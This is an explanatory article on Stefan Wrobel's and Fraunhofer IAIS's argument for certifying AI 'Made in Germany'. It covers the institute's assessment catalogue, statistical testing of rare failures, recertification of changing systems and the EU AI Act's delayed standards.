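# Stefan Wrobel's case for testing and certifying AI "Made in Germany"

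## Who Stefan Wrobel is and what he argues

Stefan Wrobel is a German computer scientist. He directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, and is a professor of computer science at the University of Bonn. Since 2019 he has argued that neutral experts should test AI systems against agreed criteria and certify the ones that pass, so that companies and citizens have good reason to trust them. German politicians also hope that certified AI could become a brand, "AI made in Germany", and give the country's industry an advantage abroad.

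### His posts

Wrobel's field is machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data instead of following rules that programmers write. He studied in Bonn and at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, took his doctorate in Dortmund and taught in Magdeburg before moving to Bonn and Sankt Augustin in 2002. The German Informatics Society made him a fellow in 2022. Its jury praised his early work on machine learning and the many industrial applications that grew out of it, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Ausgezeichnet* (2022).

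He still held both posts on 4 December 2026, going by Fraunhofer IAIS's *Our research network*, and also headed the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information Technology. His institute also leads KI.NRW, a platform that the state of North Rhine-Westphalia set up at the end of 2018 to move AI from research into business. Christian Temath became KI.NRW's managing director in September 2020, according to Rise of AI's *Dr. Christian Temath*, so Wrobel does not run it from day to day.

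DIN, the German standards institute, lists Wrobel as a member of the coordination group that three federal ministries founded in May 2021 to put Germany's roadmap for AI standards into practice. The group had 21 members, according to eco's *Inaugural Meeting of the German AI Standardisation and Conformity Coordination Group*. DIN's list also includes people from IBM, Bosch, the metalworkers' union IG Metall and the association of technical inspection agencies (TÜV). But the list still uses old names for the ministries, so it may be out of date, and it is unclear whether Wrobel is still a member in December 2026.

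Wrobel's institute has a stake in his argument. In his keynote *Assessing AI Trustworthiness*, Wrobel (2022) said that the institute develops AI systems, safeguards them, assesses them and helps to design standards for them. His case for testing AI is therefore also a case for a service that the institute offers to companies, and the institute can count as an independent tester only of systems that it did not build. These points do not refute Wrobel, but they are reasons to look for evidence from outside Fraunhofer.

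### What certification means

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or process meets requirements set in advance. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* ("Certification of AI systems"), a November 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, distinguishes three levels according to who does the checking: the maker (first party), the customer (second party) or an independent outsider (third party). Certification belongs to the third and highest level. An independent body confirms, usually for a limited time, that a product, process or person meets stated standards. The law sometimes requires this, as with medical devices, but most certification is voluntary.

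A quality seal (in German, *Gütesiegel*) is weaker than a certificate. It marks a product as having certain properties, but in principle anyone can design and award one, and the manufacturers in an industry often agree on the criteria among themselves. Accreditation, the official recognition that a certifying body is competent, gives a certificate more weight. In Germany, the national accreditation body DAkkS grants it for a limited period, after a review that includes the certifier's own test catalogues.

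The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages (Ziegler-Kiefer, 2025, in *Trusted AI*), sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that selects job candidates, require a conformity assessment and other safeguards. Chatbot providers must be open about their chatbots, and minimal-risk software such as spam filters is left alone. The provider can carry out some conformity assessments itself, so an assessment does not necessarily involve an outside tester or lead to a certificate.

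### What he has said since 2019

The plan became public, along with the slogan, on 22 May 2019 at an IT security congress in Bonn. Andreas Pinkwart, then economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, said that certification would secure the quality mark "KI Made in Germany" (KI is the German abbreviation for AI) by making reliable, safe technology easy to recognise. In the press release, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), Wrobel's deputy Dirk Hecker spoke for the institute. He praised its project partner, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), but did not mention the national mark.

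Six weeks later, when the project's white paper came out, Wrobel said in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2019) that certification was meant to help set "quality standards for AI made in Europe". He also wanted it to encourage responsible use of the technology and fair competition. Unlike the minister, he spoke of Europe rather than Germany, and he did not promise anyone an advantage.

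Wrobel wrote the white paper *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* with Cremers, Englander and ten others. It was meant to lay the groundwork for a catalogue that accredited inspectors could use to check whether an AI application is technically reliable and whether its use is lawful and ethically acceptable. Because the inspections would cover law and ethics, philosophers from Bonn and lawyers from Cologne joined the computer scientists. The team chose six areas for inspection: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, security, and reliability. It hoped to have a first version ready by early 2020. The institute published the AI Assessment Catalog, in German, in 2021.

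Their case for certification starts with economic growth. They cite a McKinsey forecast that AI could add around $13 trillion to global economic activity by 2030, and they argue that such growth will last only if people trust the technology enough. Users can hardly check an AI application themselves, because it often uses very large amounts of data and a highly complex model. Professional, neutral inspectors can check it for them, which can create trust and acceptance. A common standard also lets buyers compare different suppliers' products.

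This is thin evidence. The forecast is about AI in general, not certificates. The team supports its claim that growth depends on trust with a scenario about facial recognition at a Berlin railway station, when the claim needs figures on who adopts AI and who holds back. Pinkwart's welcome in the booklet uses the slogan "AI made in Germany", while the foreword on the next page, by Wrobel, the philosopher Markus Gabriel and the lawyer Frauke Rostalski, uses "Made in Europe".

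On 24 November 2020 Wrobel and Arne Schönbohm, then president of the BSI, signed an agreement to develop test procedures that could become a basis for technical standards. The first large project under it, *Zertifizierte KI* ("Certified AI"), would begin in early 2021 with three universities, DIN and companies including several from the DAX 30, then the index of Germany's largest listed firms. The companies would say which tests they needed, help set the criteria and take part in pilot assessments.

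In *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020), Fraunhofer IAIS's release on the agreement, Wrobel promised reliable standards for developing and evaluating AI systems, announced first tests with companies for the following year, and said that it was time to set the course towards certification. Schönbohm said that trust arises partly from transparent testing, evaluation and certification. The economic claims came from Pinkwart and the press office. Pinkwart, a state minister, said that certification strengthens trust and that people abroad also recognise it as an important competitive advantage. The press office wrote that AI systems should be trustworthy and reliable so that companies can gain decisive advantages from using them. A DIN brochure explains that the federal economics ministry also wanted to make "KI - Made in Germany" a strong brand and commissioned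 the standards roadmap for that purpose.

Wrobel's keynote of 13 December 2022 was subtitled "Necessity, Potential, or Illusion". In it, he gave companies three reasons to care about trustworthy AI: it reliably generates business value, it meets society's expectations and so protects their own brand, and it keeps them within the law.

He illustrated business value with a failure. Google had developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the retina with an accuracy above 90 percent, the level of a human expert. Eleven clinics in Thailand then tried it over eight months. The system rejected more than a fifth of the cases because the scans were poor, staff spent extra time retaking images and looking after patients, and processing in the cloud caused long delays. The example supports a premise of Wrobel's argument, that a good score in the laboratory does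 not guarantee value in use, so a test has to cover the setting in which a system will work. It is less clear that a certificate would have helped, since an examiner who looked only at the model's accuracy might well have passed it.

The slides also contain the boldest claim of Wrobel's own, that the institute's catalogue "sets standards for AI product assessments on the market". He wrote this about CertAI, a service of the reinsurer Munich Re that draws on the catalogue and provides a quality seal and a detailed report. His claim is about the market for testing AI, not about how German industry will fare.

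By February 2025 Wrobel's vocabulary had changed. The institute had opened a department called "AI Assurance and Assessments" under Maximilian Poretschkin, a leader of the 2019 project. Wrobel did not mention certification, but said the department would help the institute serve companies that want quality assurance that is technically sound, secure in regulatory terms and economically efficient. The AI Act was in force by then, and a company with legal duties to meet will care what the checks cost. The press office again went further than Wrobel, calling the catalogue a kind of gold standard in Germany in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025). When the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the institute's parent organisation, commented in October 2025 on how Germany should apply the Act, it was its president, Holger Hanselka, who spoke of Europe holding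 its own in the competition for trustworthy AI.

The releases, foreword and slides are all prepared texts. In them, Pinkwart and the press office, not Wrobel, promise German industry an edge. People often speak more freely to journalists, and if Wrobel made the same promise in an interview, the attribution would change.

### Four benefits, and the chain they form

Wrobel led the November 2020 white paper *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* with the ethicist Jessica Heesen and the computer scientist Jörn Müller-Quade. It goes further than his quoted statements and lists four ways certification can help bring AI into use. The list comes from a shorter paper with the same title, from earlier that year, in which Heesen gives most of the reasoning.

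Certification makes it possible to uphold social and economic principles such as legal certainty about liability, data protection and IT security. Without it, companies or states with other values might set the standards by acting first. Certification also builds citizens' trust and makes it easier to choose an AI system, since the many buyers who lack the expertise to judge one can rely on the experts' test, the certifying body's reputation and clear criteria. Heesen adds that certification can make employees more open to AI at work and can create trust between businesses, above all among suppliers of components for AI systems.

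Certification can also lead to better products, meaning ones closer to European values. Developers know the criteria from the start and compete to meet them, which may raise trust in the certificate. Finally, certification can influence markets at home and abroad. Heesen is much bolder on this point than Wrobel has been in his own name. A trustworthy brand, "KI made in Europe", could set European suppliers apart from Chinese and American ones, raise their products' value and sales and, at best, spread the European criteria around the world.

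Both papers include caveats about certification. Heesen warns that it is no cure-all and can never rule out every harm. Heesen and colleagues fear that it could keep start-ups and smaller firms out of the market, and that research could fall behind if a competitor switches to technology that needs no certificate. They note that a certificate stays the same while an AI system and its surroundings change, and that in November 2020 hardly any recognised standard was concrete enough to certify against. They also do not want every system to be certified. In their view, the need depends on criticality, meaning how much harm a system could do in a given use, weighed with how far people can avoid or override it.

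Wrobel argues that testing leads to certification, certification to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to a competitive advantage. To certify AI, examiners need methods for testing software that learns from data and standards for judging the results, which were the subject of the agreement with the BSI. For a certificate to create trust, people have to notice it, understand it and believe the body behind it. Trust then leads to adoption only where distrust was the obstacle. In his keynote, Wrobel cited a survey of managers that put lack of trust among the three main obstacles to using AI. A certificate doesn't address the other two, a shortage of expertise and a limited supply of AI products.

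The step from adoption to advantage is the least precise, because "advantage" is used in three senses. The press office meant an advantage for companies that use AI, Heesen meant one for European suppliers of AI, and Pinkwart meant one for North Rhine-Westphalia and Germany as places to do business. An advantage for European suppliers is hard to reconcile with fair competition, the aim Wrobel named in 2019. If a certificate is open to every supplier, buyers can compare a German product with an American or a Chinese one on equal terms. European firms then gain an advantage only if they can earn the certificate sooner or more cheaply than their rivals, or if their rivals do not seek it.

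## How the Fraunhofer assessment of an AI system works

### When a system needs a test

Heesen and colleagues expect most AI systems to cause no trouble and would require certificates only for the more critical ones. They judge how critical a system is by its use as well as its software. The same image-recognition program can be harmless for sorting holiday photos but critical for steering a car.

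One half of the judgement is possible harm, which includes death, injury and damage to the environment, privacy and fair treatment. An assessor must consider how likely the harm is given the number of users, how severe it would be, how long it would last and whether anyone could contain it. Links to other systems usually raise criticality because a fault can spread along them, but they can also lower it if one of those systems acts as a safeguard.

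The other half is people's room to act, which depends on whether they can avoid the system, switch off some of its functions or choose a different product, and know enough to do so. No formula combines the two halves. A threat to life weighs heavily even where people can intervene. A robot vacuum cleaner, however, can work unsupervised in an empty flat without being critical, though that changes if it collects data about the household and sends them to the manufacturer.

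At the lowest level of criticality, spam filters and plagiarism detectors need no certificate, although their makers can adopt a code of conduct or request a certificate voluntarily. Where criticality is higher, the state could oblige manufacturers to agree on their own rules or have customers check their suppliers. An algorithm that allocates university places should have a certificate from an independent body, and credit scoring by a company with great market power should have one from a public authority. Self-driving cars need official approval, which involves testing them against requirements set by law. At the highest level, the state may restrict or ban a use, such as identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features.

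Criticality also determines how deep a test should go. At lower levels of criticality, the maker's documents can be enough, while at higher levels examiners should run their own tests. But Heesen and colleagues do not define the exact boundaries between levels, which they think would take detailed studies of many more cases. For voluntary certification, they leave the judgement to companies and developers, who have a reason to rate their own systems as harmless. The AI Act has since set its own legal boundaries, so the levels are now mainly a guide for systems that the law does not require anyone to test.

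### Six dimensions and four steps

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), also called the AI Assessment Catalog, is a 160-page guide to testing an AI system, written for both developers and examiners. Wrobel is one of its ten authors, all of whom worked at Fraunhofer IAIS or in Bonn's computer science department. The lawyers and philosophers of the 2019 team are not among them, but the catalogue builds on that team's account of the six areas for inspection, which it renames "dimensions".

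| Dimension | What the examiner asks | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the system put people at an unjustified disadvantage? | 2 |
| Autonomy and control | Does the division of work between people and system suit the task, and can people step in? | 2 |
| Transparency | Can users and experts understand the results, and can experts reproduce them? | 4 |
| Reliability | Are the outputs correct, even when the input is noisy or unexpected? | 5 |
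| Safety and security | Does the system prevent accidents and withstand attacks? | 3 |
| Data protection | Does it keep personal data and trade secrets safe? | 3 |

The examiner looks at more than the trained model. The model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs make up the "AI component". The "embedding" is the other software and equipment that connect the component to its users or to a larger machine. The catalogue applies only to learned systems and leaves out ordinary code quality and hardware security, which have their own standards. It also does not cover interactions between AI components, which is a gap for products that combine several models.

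An assessment has four steps: a risk analysis, measurable targets, documented measures and an assurance argument. The first two turn general aims into specific criteria. In the risk analysis, the examiner rates the potential damage from a failure in each dimension as low, medium or high, and drops any dimension rated low. Fairness, for instance, may not matter for a factory system that neither processes personal data nor has much effect on people. Reliability can never be rated low, because if wrong outputs did no damage, a random generator could replace the system.

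The examiner then divides each remaining dimension into its risk areas, such as correct results on normal input or robustness against disturbances. For every risk area, the developer works out what could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable, and sets criteria that show whether the system stays within that limit. The criteria should be numerical where possible.

The catalogue contains no pass marks. Poretschkin and colleagues explain that any fixed limit would be too lax for some systems and too strict for others. Their example is machine translation, for which Germany's roadmap for AI standards uses the BLEU score, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. The roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Under the catalogue, developers set such figures themselves and have to justify them.

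Because suppliers set their own targets, two products can both pass after being held to different ones, and a buyer who sees only the result cannot tell which product is better. In 2019 Wrobel and his co-authors promised that a common standard would let buyers compare products. The catalogue provides a common procedure, but comparison also requires common targets for each type of product.

In the last two steps, the developer first documents measures in four groups: the data, the AI component, the embedding and the operation of the system. Depending on the measure, the evidence is a written explanation, a test report or a process description. The developer then argues from the measures that the system meets its criteria, from the criteria that each risk area is under control, and from the risk areas that each dimension is. A system that misses a criterion does not automatically fail the assessment.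 The developer records the missed criterion, and the remaining risk is rated as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable in the summary of the dimension.

Finally, the examiner weighs the dimensions against each other, because improving one can harm another. A bank's credit-scoring system becomes more accurate with more data about each customer, but data protection and fairness are both reasons to use less. A simpler model may be easier to explain but worse at predicting who will repay. Adding ways for staff to intervene can also make the system easier for attackers to get into.

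In this last step, one unacceptable risk in a relevant dimension rules out a positive verdict. A system is guaranteed a positive verdict if its risks are negligible in every relevant dimension. If its risks fall between these levels, it can still count as trustworthy if the developer plausibly shows that conflicts between dimensions make the remaining risks hard to avoid, and justifies the choice of priorities. The verdict in these cases depends largely on what the examiner finds plausible, so two competent examiners could disagree.

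### An illustration: the factory camera

Suppose a factory uses a camera and a learned system to pick out faulty metal parts. This example is not from the catalogue. The assessment would leave out fairness. It would rate the risk from poor reliability as high if a missed fault could injure someone, as with a brake part, and as medium if it would only cause delays and moderate costs. The developer sets a target of missing fewer than 1% of faulty parts, and the test must show with 95% confidence that the system meets it.

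The examiner presents 1,000 faulty parts that the system did not see in training, and it misses four. The observed miss rate is 0.4%, but that could be luck. The examiner therefore looks for the upper bound: the true miss rate p at which a system would have only a 5% chance of doing this well or better. With n parts and k misses, p is the solution of

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

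where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. For four misses in 1,000 the bound is about 0.91%, and the system passes. For five it is about 1.05%, and the system fails, although it missed only half a percent of the parts.

The result depends heavily on how many faulty parts the factory can supply. With fewer than 299, the system cannot pass even if it finds every one. With 1,000, a system whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would still fail more often than not. Good factories produce few faulty parts, so collecting enough to test against a demanding target can be slow and expensive.

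The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 parts are a fair sample of the faults that will occur in production. If they all come from one batch, the bound is weak evidence about the next batch. The assurance argument has to address this gap and several others.

The assessment starts with the data. The developer describes which parts, faults and lighting conditions the system is meant to handle, and shows that the training and test data cover them. For a machine that sorts apples, the catalogue suggests testing every combination of colour, variety and size, and the same approach would work for metal parts. The developer also explains who labelled the parts as faulty, how the labels were checked, and how the team kept training images out of the test set.

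The argument needs a limit on the AI component's false alarms as well as its miss rate, because a camera that rejects every part misses no faults but is useless. The developer must also look for hidden weaknesses. The catalogue describes a system that recognised ships mainly by the pattern of waves around them. Its developers then retrained it on more varied water. A factory camera could similarly learn to recognise the tray on which faulty parts usually lie.

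Robustness needs its own targets, so the developer lists likely disturbances, such as a dirty lens, poor light or a part lying at an angle, and states how much of each the system should tolerate. The test then has to include these disturbances, because training on images turned by 90 degrees does not necessarily prepare a system for a part lying at 45 degrees.

The examiner tests the embedding on the real production line and also checks there whether the system works fast enough. Such tests could have revealed the problems in the Thai clinics from Wrobel's keynote.

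The developer needs a process for noticing new kinds of faults and gradual loss of accuracy while the system is in use. A system can pass before deployment if the planned process looks adequate. Later checks, including recertification, assess whether the process works in practice.

If the camera had missed five parts, it would have failed its reliability target. The examiner would then have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, perhaps because a worker inspects the parts again. Accepting the risk may be sensible, but it means a system can receive a positive verdict without meeting every target.

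### From the catalogue to practice

The catalogue came out about a year and a half later than planned, and an English translation followed in January 2023. In his foreword, Pinkwart wrote that certification could above all secure the competitiveness of "our companies". The introduction, which Wrobel co-wrote, says more cautiously that marketable assessments can contribute to branding and so create competitive advantages. Although this claim is about products that pass a test rather than German industry, it brings Wrobel closer to Pinkwart's position than his quoted statements do.

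The ZERTIFIZIERTE KI project, which grew out of the agreement with the BSI, was meant to turn the method into tests that outside examiners could carry out. A white paper on testing tools that came out of the project in May 2023, Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* ("Systematically testing and safeguarding AI applications"), proposes three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an examiner reviews documents, for example with the help of the catalogue. The middle level adds technical tests by qualified examiners. The highest also requires a formal, structured proof that the developer has dealt with all AI risks. In 2023, researchers were still working out how to produce such a proof for many kinds of model. A buyer therefore needs to know the level of an assessment as well as its result.

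The middle level depends on software because nobody can inspect millions of parameters by hand. AIBench compares models under identical conditions, using repeated runs and statistical tests. ScrutinAI displays images, predictions and background data side by side so that a specialist can look for patterns in the errors. The institute has tried ScrutinAI on a system that analyses CT scans.

Other tools search for weaknesses that don't show up in an average score. Semantic testing splits the test data by a property that people understand, such as the colour of a car, and checks whether the system does worse on one group. A fuzzing tool changes test inputs at random and keeps the changes that cause errors or activate parts of the network that earlier tests barely touched. RuleCreator turns errors into if-then rules, for example "if the speaker is a man with a Frisian accent, the speech system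 fails".

The institute also developed a method for estimating how uncertain a model is about each output. In one driving example, a system reported four objects, two of which did not exist. Both false reports had high estimated uncertainty, so other software could have filtered them out.

Fraunhofer took its assessment tools to the Hannover Messe trade fair in April 2023, according to its *Designing Trustworthy and Transparent AI Systems Using Assessment Tools* (2023). Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* recommends them to testing and certification bodies as well as developers. The May 2023 white paper sensibly calls for official criteria for approving the tools themselves, because high-risk products will depend on such tests to reach the market.

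Wrobel described a pilot assessment in his December 2022 keynote. A large media company was developing a system that wrote football reports from live match data, to help its journalists publish faster. The institute examined a demonstration version for reliability, transparency, and autonomy and control, three of the six dimensions. It identified risks and weaknesses and recommended ways to use the system safely. Wrobel did not say whether the system passed, which is understandable because it was unfinished. The pilot shows that the method can help developers, but it provides little evidence about certification.

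CertAI, the Munich Re service from the same keynote, is closer to a commercial test. It assesses systems that are finished or already in use, covering both the product and the process behind it. The institute was its technology partner and helped with the technical product assessments. Customers receive a quality seal rather than a certificate.

The institute now offers much more than testing. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* lists advice on standards and the AI Act, technical safeguards, automated testing laboratories and training courses. Clients who order an assessment receive a scientific evaluation report. The institute is also a scientific partner in MISSION KI, which is developing a voluntary quality standard for lower-risk systems.

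Some of this work concerns generative AI. For an international technology company, the institute is developing software that finds and reduces bias in the training texts of large language models. It has also adapted the catalogue's method to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and other products. As Fraunhofer IAIS's *Studies and white papers* explains, the assessment still starts from the particular application, but the examiner also considers risks from the underlying model. This extension is reasonable, although the catalogue requires a good deal of information about training data, and a developer who rents a model from another company may know little about it.

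An assessment can end in a report, a quality seal or a certificate, according to the Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*. It is unclear how often Fraunhofer's assessments have ended in a certificate. Neither Wrobel's slides nor the institute's list of services shows how many systems Fraunhofer has assessed, how many fell short or whether an accredited body has certified any of them. Pinkwart's foreword mentions successful pilot assessments with companies but doesn't give a number. Accredited certificates may exist, but the results these documents describe are reports, recommendations and a seal.

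## Whether systems that learn from data can be certified

If AI certificates are still rare, it may be because the technology is not ready for them. Wrobel has acknowledged this doubt. The subtitle of his 2022 keynote lists "illusion" as one of three possibilities, and the two papers on certification he co-wrote in 2020 contain most of the technical objections.

### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify

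An examiner can check a bolt against a required length and load. With a system that detects pedestrians in camera images, the examiner has no complete description of correct behaviour to check against, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. This is also why developers have to train the system on examples.

In the shorter of the two papers, Heesen and colleagues add that it is hard to choose metrics and thresholds and to decide which answers to tolerate. It can be unclear what counts as part of the system, since an examiner could look at the data, the algorithm, the whole application or the people who work with it. Researchers had also not settled how to verify deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

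Jörn Müller-Quade, a professor of cryptography in Karlsruhe and a co-author of both papers, agrees that certification becomes much harder when experts cannot follow how a system reaches its decisions. He still supports it for critical systems such as self-driving cars, because customers are even less able to judge a black box. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Jörn Müller-Quade*, he suggests sometimes combining AI with protection mechanisms that experts understand well. For instance, a learned system could plan a factory robot's movements, while a simple light barrier, which an examiner can fully specify and check, cuts the power when someone comes too close.

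This works where a simple rule can keep the system within safe limits. It helps less where the wrong answer is itself the harm, as when a system overlooks a tumour. The examiner then has to collect cases with known answers and measure how often the system gets them wrong. This requires enough cases and doctors who agree on the labels, but not a definition of a tumour.

### Rare failures

The factory camera had to miss fewer than 1% of faulty parts. When lives are at stake, the target may be far lower, which would require more tests.

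Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper bound on p with 95% confidence, the examiner looks for the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

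p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the examiner can put the failure rate at about 1% at most, which agrees with the minimum of 299 parts in the camera example. Showing that a system fails at most once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure.

One failure among the three million raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million. Good systems can therefore fail the test by bad luck. Even a system ten times as reliable as required, with one failure in ten million uses, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million uses.

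Whether three million tests are feasible depends on what a test involves. If each test is one image, a computer that processes 100 images a second would finish in just over eight hours. Labelling the images at ten seconds each would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work. If each test is an hour of driving, one car would need about 340 years and a thousand cars would need about four months.

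The tests must also be independent and drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used. Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one. Images of sunny roads don't show how the system performs in snow. If developers fix the failures and repeat the same tests, a run without failures no longer supports the bound, because they have fitted the system to those tests.

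The German car industry worked on these problems in KI-Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), a research project planned to run from July 2019 to June 2022. Volkswagen led it, with Wrobel's institute as deputy leader and scientific coordinator. The 25 partners had a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million from the federal economics ministry. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Absicherung* (2020), the partners planned to develop software that detects pedestrians and to train and test it mainly on computer-generated images. They would build a chain of argument from measurements of its performance to justify its use in highly automated cars.

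Computer-generated images are attractive because the program that draws a pedestrian also records where the pedestrian is, and developers can produce as many rare scenes as they like. But the scenes reflect the designers' idea of traffic, so the 3/n rule applies only to that artificial world. Developers need separate evidence that it resembles real streets.

By May 2020 the project had brought together specialists in AI, computer graphics and functional safety who had largely worked separately. It also aimed for an industry-wide consensus on how to safeguard such software, in dialogue with certification bodies. The release was published two years before the project's planned end, so it is evidence of these aims but not that a pedestrian detector met a safety target.

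A second safeguard can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million, and about 3,000 tests of each device without a miss would support that figure, though with somewhat less confidence. But independence is a strong assumption, since both devices may miss a child behind a parked van.

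Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, worries about the size of the data. In *Who will check the AI checking system?*, a Börsen-Zeitung interview given when the AI Act was new, he said that a coming data set would probably contain 100 billion images, more than people could ever look at. Auditors would need AI systems to check it, and somebody would have to check those systems. He expects that auditors will have to rely on good random samples, and that the authorities will need technical expertise to do this.

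Under the 3/n rule, an inspector who draws 3,000 images at random and finds nothing wrong can conclude that at most about 0.1% of the set is defective, however large the set is. In a set of 100 billion images, that could still be 100 million. Sampling can therefore expose a widespread fault, such as data that come mainly from Western countries, but still miss a large number of harmful images.

Kersting doubts whether auditors can keep pace with AI, but he does not oppose testing it. He called the EU's basic approach sensible and rejected the suggestion that it had passed the Act too early.

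Statistical testing is good enough for many ordinary products, since 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of one in a thousand. For the most dangerous uses, testing alone can't justify a certificate, so the assurance argument also has to rely heavily on safeguards, the system's design and records from its use.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Even a large test can mislead if its conditions differ from those in use, as they did in the Thai clinics Wrobel mentioned in his keynote. Google's eye-disease system had an accuracy above 90% but rejected more than 20% of the cases there. The results show that a single accuracy figure can be a poor measure of how well a system works in use. They were published in 2020 and concern one early product, so they don't show how well medical AI works today.

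Accuracy figures usually cover only the images a system grades. If a system rejects 20% of images and grades 90% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct answer to only 72 patients in 100. An examiner assessing whether the system helps patients has to count the rejected images too.

One remedy is to test in the clinic and limit the certificate to the test conditions, such as a type of camera and a minimum image quality. In the November 2020 white paper, Heesen and colleagues include a check on whether a system's functional limits are marked, but they make it a voluntary part of a "certification plus" rather than a minimum criterion. The Thai trial is a good reason to make the check compulsory.

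Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who heads the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment, thinks no assessment before deployment can close the gap entirely. In acatech's *The systems need a regular technical examination* (2021), he argued that people misuse systems and find unexpected uses for them, and that data from the future do not exist. A rating of low criticality is therefore only an initial assumption.

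Grunwald compares AI systems to cars and wants "some kind of TÜV" to check them regularly. His argument supports basing a certificate on continued checks rather than on a single test before sale.

### Certificates for systems that change

A certificate describes a system at one moment. Some learned systems keep learning in use, and others change with each update. Even a system that no longer learns or gets updated can get worse, because its surroundings change or its sensors wear out and deliver poorer data. Müller-Quade therefore considers a one-off certificate insufficient and wants certification to become an open process.

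The white paper's main proposal is recertification at regular intervals for systems that keep learning, like the roadworthiness inspection of a car. The intervals could grow longer if no irregularities appear, or if the developer proves that further learning cannot make the system less safe. A recall would always require a new assessment.

The weak point is the time between inspections, because an update can change a learned system overnight, while brake pads wear down over months. Under the 3/n rule, the count of failure-free tests also restarts with each new version, since earlier results apply only to the old one. The white paper nevertheless allows lighter tests at recertification and suggests that the manufacturer's benchmarks might be enough. That would save effort, but the independent examiner would then depend on the manufacturer's figures.

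Examiners could find out what has changed by comparing the current version with a frozen copy of an old one. Much of this comparison needs no labelled data. Suppose both versions sort the same 100,000 new images into "faulty" and "sound" and disagree on 200. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the new version's error rate on the 100,000 images can be at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the old one's. Experts need to inspect only the 200 images to see which version is better.

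Comparing the two versions reveals changes in the system but not in the world. If a new kind of fault appears that neither version recognises, both will give the same wrong answer. Examiners therefore still need some freshly labelled cases from current use.

With certification by module, manufacturers would not have to repeat the whole assessment after every change. A carmaker that improves its lane-keeping assistant would recertify only that part. This requires a design with separable parts. Manufacturers would still have to test the whole car because, as Heesen and colleagues warn, a new part can have unintended effects on the others. For example, a new pedestrian detector might detect people earlier but raise more false alarms, and braking software that suited the old detector would then brake too often.

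An examiner can also certify the process by which a company develops and maintains its AI. Such a certificate can remain valid when the product changes, but it is evidence about how the company works, and a careful company can still build a system that fails too often. The white paper proposes lower requirements in the later product test for systems developed under a certified process. This is reasonable only to the extent that good processes lead to good products.

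Together, these methods can work for systems that are updated occasionally. The developer can hold back each new version until an examiner has compared it with the old one and tested both the changed part and the whole system. A system that learns continuously from its users has no stable version to test, so in critical uses it may be best to switch off learning between assessments.

### Standards and the AI Act's timetable

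Examiners also need standards to test against, and hardly any were concrete enough in 2020. Part of the work since then has been to adapt old standards. Wrobel's keynote describes a project with DIN, planned for 2022 and 2023, to review whether more than 30,000 existing standards are suitable for AI. His institute contributed a prototype AI tool for the review.

Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. Without one, the company has to show compliance in some other way and has less certainty that the authorities will accept it.

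European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records delays to the standards for high-risk systems. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025. Both bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025.

On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it helps with certifying a company's processes. The other standards were still in development as of October, so examiners had no harmonised standard for how accurate or robust a product must be.

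Partly because the standards were missing, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as software that sorts job applications, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety rules.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later date does not change this. The extra time is still useful for certification, provided the standards bodies finish before the new dates.

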